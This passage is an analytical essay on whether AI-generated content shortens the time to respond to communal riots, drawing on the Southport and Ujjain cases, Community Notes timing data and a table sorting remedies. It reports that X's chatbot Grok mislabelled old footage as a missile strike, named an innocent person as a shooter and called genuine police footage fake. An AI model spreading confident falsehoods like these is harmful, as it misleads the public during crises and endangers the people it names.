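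The post with the giant appeared five days after the attack on the Southport mosque, which suggests that such pictures did not start the riots. A plain text message could have given the same time and place. AI probably let more people make posters, because they no longer needed to know how to draw, but this only increased the number of posters.

Channel3Now, the website that published a false name for the attacker, is a better candidate. Stockwell calls it an AI-driven news aggregator with minimal human oversight, set up through a service that offers AI-written content to people who want passive income. The site presented the invented name as news, but anyone could have typed that name, or the earlier false claims, in seconds without AI.

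### Ujjain, September 2026

Ujjain, a city in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, is widening a road for a large Hindu pilgrimage in 2028, and part of the Shahi Masjid mosque stood in the way. That part measured about nine feet by four, according to Mehta's *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (2026). According to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026), the state's High Court had cleared the way for the work 19 days before the violence, and protests had been going on since Saturday 26 September.

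The mosque committee agreed late on Sunday night to remove the section itself. The New Indian Express reports that protesters then dispersed. Police told the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (*उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव*, 2026) that people had been gathering at the mosque since Sunday night and that the crowd grew on Monday morning as word spread that the work was starting.

| Date and time | Event | Time from word of the demolition |
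|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Protests begin | 2 days before |
| 27 September | An Instagram post calls people to a nearby square | The day before |
| Night of 27–28 September | Police deploy; the committee reaches its agreement | Hours before |
| 28 September, about 08:00 | Word spreads that the work is starting | |
| About 09:30 | Young men throw stones at the police | 1½ hours |
| By 18:16 | Police name ten suspects, five of them influencers | About 10 hours |
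| 1 October, 23:02 | Nai Dunia reports the blocking of over 100 accounts | Just over 3½ days |

The time to respond was 90 minutes if counted from when word spread, but two days if counted from the first protest. The shorter figure fits an account in which social media caused the violence, and the longer one fits an account in which a dispute escalated.

Police blame social media. They told Nai Dunia that on Monday morning one man posted a video saying the police had arrived with an excavator and everyone should hurry to the mosque. Others, they said, posted fabricated AI content and likened the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992. Jagran (2026), another Hindi newspaper, adds that some posts falsely claimed the authorities were demolishing the whole mosque.

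The police may be right about the posts, but they are the only source for the AI material, and they had an interest in blaming it rather than the demolition. Neither newspaper describes what the AI images showed, when they appeared or how many people saw them. The most urgent message in the police account came from a man talking to his phone, which requires no AI. His message was also partly true, since excavators had stood near the mosque on Sunday night and workers were removing part of the building. Nai Dunia later reported that a minaret fell and the roof was damaged during the removal, so people had some reason to fear losing more than the nine-by-four-foot part.

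Rioters in Ujjain threw stones at the police, so although the riot arose from a communal grievance, it was only loosely a case of communal violence. It is still a useful test of quick responses, because several were in place before the violence began. Nai Dunia reports that around 2,500 police had been on duty since Sunday night. On Monday morning the city's qazi, its senior Muslim cleric, released a video accepting the road widening and asking people to stay at home. Neither the deployment nor the video prevented the violence, in which six officers were injured.

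The block on the accounts came too late for this riot. Nai Dunia's report of 1 October does not give the time of the police request, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from the police and how much from the platform. India's three-hour takedown deadline starts only when the platform receives an order.

### More content or faster violence

CETaS counted at least 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related information threats played a significant role, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. They include riots, terrorist attacks and military conflicts. A list of crises involving AI material cannot show that AI made any of them worse, just as a list of riots cannot show how often a rumour leads to one. It helps to look separately at each thing AI might speed up.

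AI speeds up the production of misleading content. MIT Sloan ME's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* describes fabricated battlefield scenes that appear to have drawn hundreds of millions of views, and tools that let people produce misleading narratives in minutes. The view count measures reach in wartime, not the effect on crowds. In the earlier cases, the time needed to make content seldom delayed a riot, but AI would save time where a rumour depends on a picture and no suitable one exists.

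AI also removes the need for a translator. Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports about 2,089 AI-made "news" sites in 16 languages, though this is evidence only of more content. Indians adapted the kidnapping messages of 2018 from city to city by hand, so the gain from AI is probably largest in small languages that few people can write well.

The evidence is stronger for material that appears to prove a claim. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in late 2025, a fake image that seemed to show a survivor staging his injuries drew more than 10 million views, according to Stockwell. It fed a conspiracy theory that Israel had arranged the attack, but he reports no crowd acting on it. His example from the United States is more worrying. After a gunman shot the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, amateurs used AI to sharpen the FBI's blurry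 photographs of the suspect, and some versions changed the shape of his face. A clear picture of the wrong man could lead a mob to attack him, though nobody has documented an attack that began this way.

The effect of many variants on hash matching is mostly inferred so far. The 800 versions of the Christchurch video all came from one file, so matching could catch many of them. Two separately generated images can carry the same message without sharing any part of the picture, so a match is unlikely. None of the riots described here is known to have depended on generated images evading hash matching.

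Automated accounts can make a claim look popular. Stockwell reports that after a man drove into the crowds at Liverpool's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run for advertising revenue. This is good evidence that automation adds a great deal of content within hours, although no riot followed in this case.

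Chatbots are the newest addition, and the evidence on them is mixed. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, X's chatbot Grok identified old footage from a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the Kirk shooting, it named an innocent person as the confirmed killer. It also told users that genuine police footage was fake, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. A chatbot that searches the web in the first hour after an attack finds mostly rumours, and it may repeat them more confidently than the people who wrote them.

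But X users who doubt a post can also ask Grok to check it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok usually answers in seconds. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The comparison did not look separately at the first hours of a crisis, when there is the least information to check a post against. Fewer than a third of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

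The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that there is more AI-generated content and that some of it is more convincing, but not yet that violence follows sooner. The time left to respond was shorter in Belfast than in Southport, but the main material in Belfast was a real video.

### Old footage and new captions

Sceptics can point to the daily work of Indian fact-checkers, which includes tracing old or unrelated videos shared with false claims. In September 2026 people shared a video of a fight, claiming it showed the killing of two Muslims in West Bengal who had refused to chant "Jai Shri Ram". Anika K (2026) found in *Video From Nepal Falsely Shared As One of Communal Incident in India* that the fight had taken place in Nepal. Five days earlier, in *Old, Unrelated Video From Bangladesh Falsely Shared As One From India* (2026), she had found that a clip supposedly showing Hindus beating a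 Muslim man in India came from Bangladesh. In November another video supposedly showed Hindu nationalists attacking a mosque in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, with worshippers trapped inside, but the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the footage was of a 2022 event.

Someone who wanted a riot could have used any of these with only a new caption. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites research showing that false context is still the most common form of visual misinformation, although AI-generated material has risen rapidly. Real footage also holds up better under inspection than a fake, because only the claimed place and date are false.

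Automated persuasion has a poor record. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. The Record reported that the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention. Their seven fake journalists did better, with nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The parts that worked relied more on posing as journalists and researchers than on the volume of text.

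The sceptics are probably right about what has caused riots so far, but their argument is weaker on the speed of the response. A fact-checker can debunk an old video by finding the original, as Karen Rebelo did with the clip from Karachi. A synthetic video has no original, so the fact-checker would have to show that an event never happened or persuade people to trust a technical analysis. This could easily take longer, leaving less time to respond.

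### Detection, labels and translation

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) open *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* with real and AI-generated clips of four kinds of crisis side by side, and ask the reader to pick out the fakes before turning the page for the answers. A moderator in the first hour of a riot has to make the same judgement without the answers, which is why platforms would like software to detect the fakes.

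Software that examines only the picture would miss many cases. Of the 66 videos that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, the suspected AI element was in the sound in 21 and in the footage alone in 26. A more basic problem is that a detector establishes how a video was made, while a moderator needs to know whether it is false or calls for violence. A perfect detector would have classified the Ghaziabad video as genuine and flagged the giant, which deceived nobody. Detection helps most in a case like London, where the only dispute was over whether a recording was real and the police could announce the result.

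Labels depend largely on the person who uploads the material, and someone trying to incite a mob has no reason to apply one. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a post that was called satire and tagged "#ai" in its description but lacked the label Meta requires. People also reshared a synthetic video of an explosion on TikTok as real footage from Iran. An honest label does not always help either. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China. The authorities detained its publisher even though the video carried an AI label.

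Partial labelling may also do harm. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had none. If viewers come to expect labels on AI video, they may be more likely to believe an unlabelled fake.

Machine translation could help the moderators who were slowest in the earlier cases. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, posts stayed up because hardly anyone at the company could read them, and a moderator with a good translation could at least have understood a direct call to kill. It would help less with a caption such as "you know what you have to do", because an outsider would not understand what it meant even in an accurate translation. There is also little evidence of how much time it saves.

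A chatbot can also argue with people who already believe a falsehood. According to Stockwell, when 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a program called DebunkBot, their confidence in the theory fell by 20%, and some of the effect lasted two months. Such a program might do some good in the years between riots, but someone already on the way to attack a mosque is unlikely to stop and talk to it.

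### Community Notes

The best-measured correction system is X's Community Notes. A contributor proposes a note and others rate it. An algorithm displays the note only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one side's supporters to control which notes appear, but it takes time.

| Source | Posts | Time to a first note | Time from note to verdict |
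|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) | Health | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| *Better with Experience* (2026) | Health | 6.1 to 7.1 hours | 6.4 to 7.3 hours |

The times in the table are medians. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that notes take an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. That average excludes notes that never appeared, just as the times to a verdict exclude notes that never reached one. *Beyond the Crowd* found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never gathered enough ratings for a verdict.

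Notes on a riot could come sooner than notes on health posts, because a stabbing may attract more urgent attention. But with a 15-hour delay, a note on the first post of the false Southport name would have appeared at about eight the next morning, nearly 12 hours before the crowd reached the mosque but after most of the post's audience had seen it. In Ujjain, there were only 90 minutes to respond after word spread.

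*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If 80% of a post's audience has already seen it by then, cutting the remaining audience by 46% would keep the post from about 9% of the total (0.46 × 0.2).

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs to Community Notes on X to propose notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on the feature at X's parent company, report that the number of displayed notes per day had risen by 86% a year later. One program, the company's own Community Writer, wrote 52% of the displayed notes in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. It was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. Of the posts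 with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes.

This is a large improvement in coverage, but it reduces delay less than it appears to, because AI shortens only the wait for a draft. *Better with Experience* also notes that faster writing does not remove the wait for raters. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than that. The Community Writer deletes its own poorly performing notes to save raters' time. It also retries some posts after 45 minutes and revises some notes after one hour and three hours, so even automated writing can continue for hours.

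In February 2026, X expanded AI's role by launching Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Each round may improve the note but takes minutes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) addresses the second delay by proposing to change the rule that selects notes so that more of the good ones appear. In an emergency, that looks more useful than even faster drafting, provided that it does not let through notes that only one side would accept.

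Even a well-staffed system covers few posts. Wack and Warren's final sample contained 29,294 posts that at least one user had asked Grok to check, and 3.3% of them had a displayed note. The median displayed note came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Writing more notes also would not help users confirm that a post is true, because X does not display notes of that kind. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in that sample. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half to be accurate. In a riot, the post people doubt may be a police statement contradicting a rumour, or genuine footage of officers protecting a mosque. Unlike Community Notes, Una Hakika's staff in Kenya told people when a rumour was true as well as when it was false.

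### Sorting the remedies

Some remedies work only after someone has recognised a particular item or claim. Generative AI makes that recognition harder because it can produce new versions faster than people can judge them. Other remedies depend on different information, such as where a crowd is gathering or what really happened.

| Remedy | What someone must recognise | What generative AI changes |
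|---|---|---|
| Removing posts | Each post | The work grows with the number of versions |
| Hash matching | One file | Separately generated versions may not match it |
| Fact-checks and notes | Each claim | AI drafts faster, but people still have to judge |
| Forwarding limits | Nothing | Each automated account has its own allowance |
| Police deployment | A likely place and time | False calls to gather cost less to make |
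| Early official statement | The facts of the event | Fake police videos may weaken trust |
| Local networks | Whether a local claim is true | Little, as long as people trust the network |

An early official statement is the clearest example of a response that can address any number of false posts and videos at once. Merseyside Police knew who the Southport attacker was, and one sentence from them about his birthplace contradicted every version of the false story that he had arrived by boat. They did not need to find the posts first. In October 2026, police in Noida, near Delhi, similarly issued a public denial of claims of communal violence, shooting and deaths in their city, according to Webindia123's *Noida* (2026).

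A police response works only if people trust the police, and some of the AI-generated material of 2026 attacked that trust. *FIR registered over AI-generated video* (2026), from the Indian news site Prokerala, describes a clip of a supposed officer who resigned because the government had told him to lie about student protesters. A complainant saw it on 31 July, and the police had opened a case by the next day. In October the Delhi police arrested a man for allegedly sharing an AI-generated video of someone in police uniform mistreating a woman at a protest, according to Webindia123's *Delhi* (2026). Cases like these take a day or more, and an arrest may do little to restore trust among people who already see the police as an opponent.

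Police deployment does not depend on what a video shows, but commanders still have to choose where to send officers. In Belfast nothing happened at most of the 26 places on the WhatsApp list. If anyone can produce a convincing list for every town in minutes, false alarms could spread a force as thinly as real riots do. AI may also help police decide where to go. Stockwell reports that a monitoring tool called SMART showed how quickly the false claims about Southport had spread and in which areas they were concentrated. That analysis came after the riots, though, and mapping angry posts does not predict where a crowd will meet.

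Ujjain shows the limits of the local approach. The qazi was trusted, he spoke before the violence, and his video did not need to refute any particular post. But he was asking people to accept a real loss, which is harder than telling them that a kidnapping never happened. Local networks and official statements both work best against false rumours.

CETaS researchers want the British government to write a crisis plan specifically for AI, Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. They are right that existing plans are too slow for AI-generated disinformation. But the first hour of the response should be the same whether a video is AI-made, old or real, because waiting to establish that it is AI-made would delay the response when speed matters most.

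To see how much the sorting matters, suppose 1,000 people have seen a false clip and the audience doubles every two hours. Based on rounded measurements for health posts, people take six hours to write a note and six more to approve it. The formula from the first section then gives the size of the audience when the note appears.

| Situation | Doubling time | Delay | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write and rate the note | 2 hours | 12 hours | 64,000 |
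| AI writes it at once, people rate it | 2 hours | 6 hours | 8,000 |
| The same, but automated accounts double the speed of spread | 1 hour | 6 hours | 64,000 |
| The same, with a tenfold slowdown in sharing | 10 hours | 6 hours | About 1,500 |

AI removes half the delay in the second row and cancels the gain in the third. The last row uses the tenfold slowdown that Melo and colleagues found when they simulated WhatsApp's forwarding limits. Real audiences would level off before 64,000 if the clip concerned one town, and a limit on another platform might slow the spread less.

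If somebody posts ten different versions, each with its own 1,000 initial viewers and each needing its own note, the total in the second row rises from 8,000 to 80,000. It would probably rise further, because the same raters would have ten notes to judge. With the tenfold slowdown, the total is about 15,000. The ten uploads reach two-thirds of those people directly, so a forwarding limit does not reduce their number.
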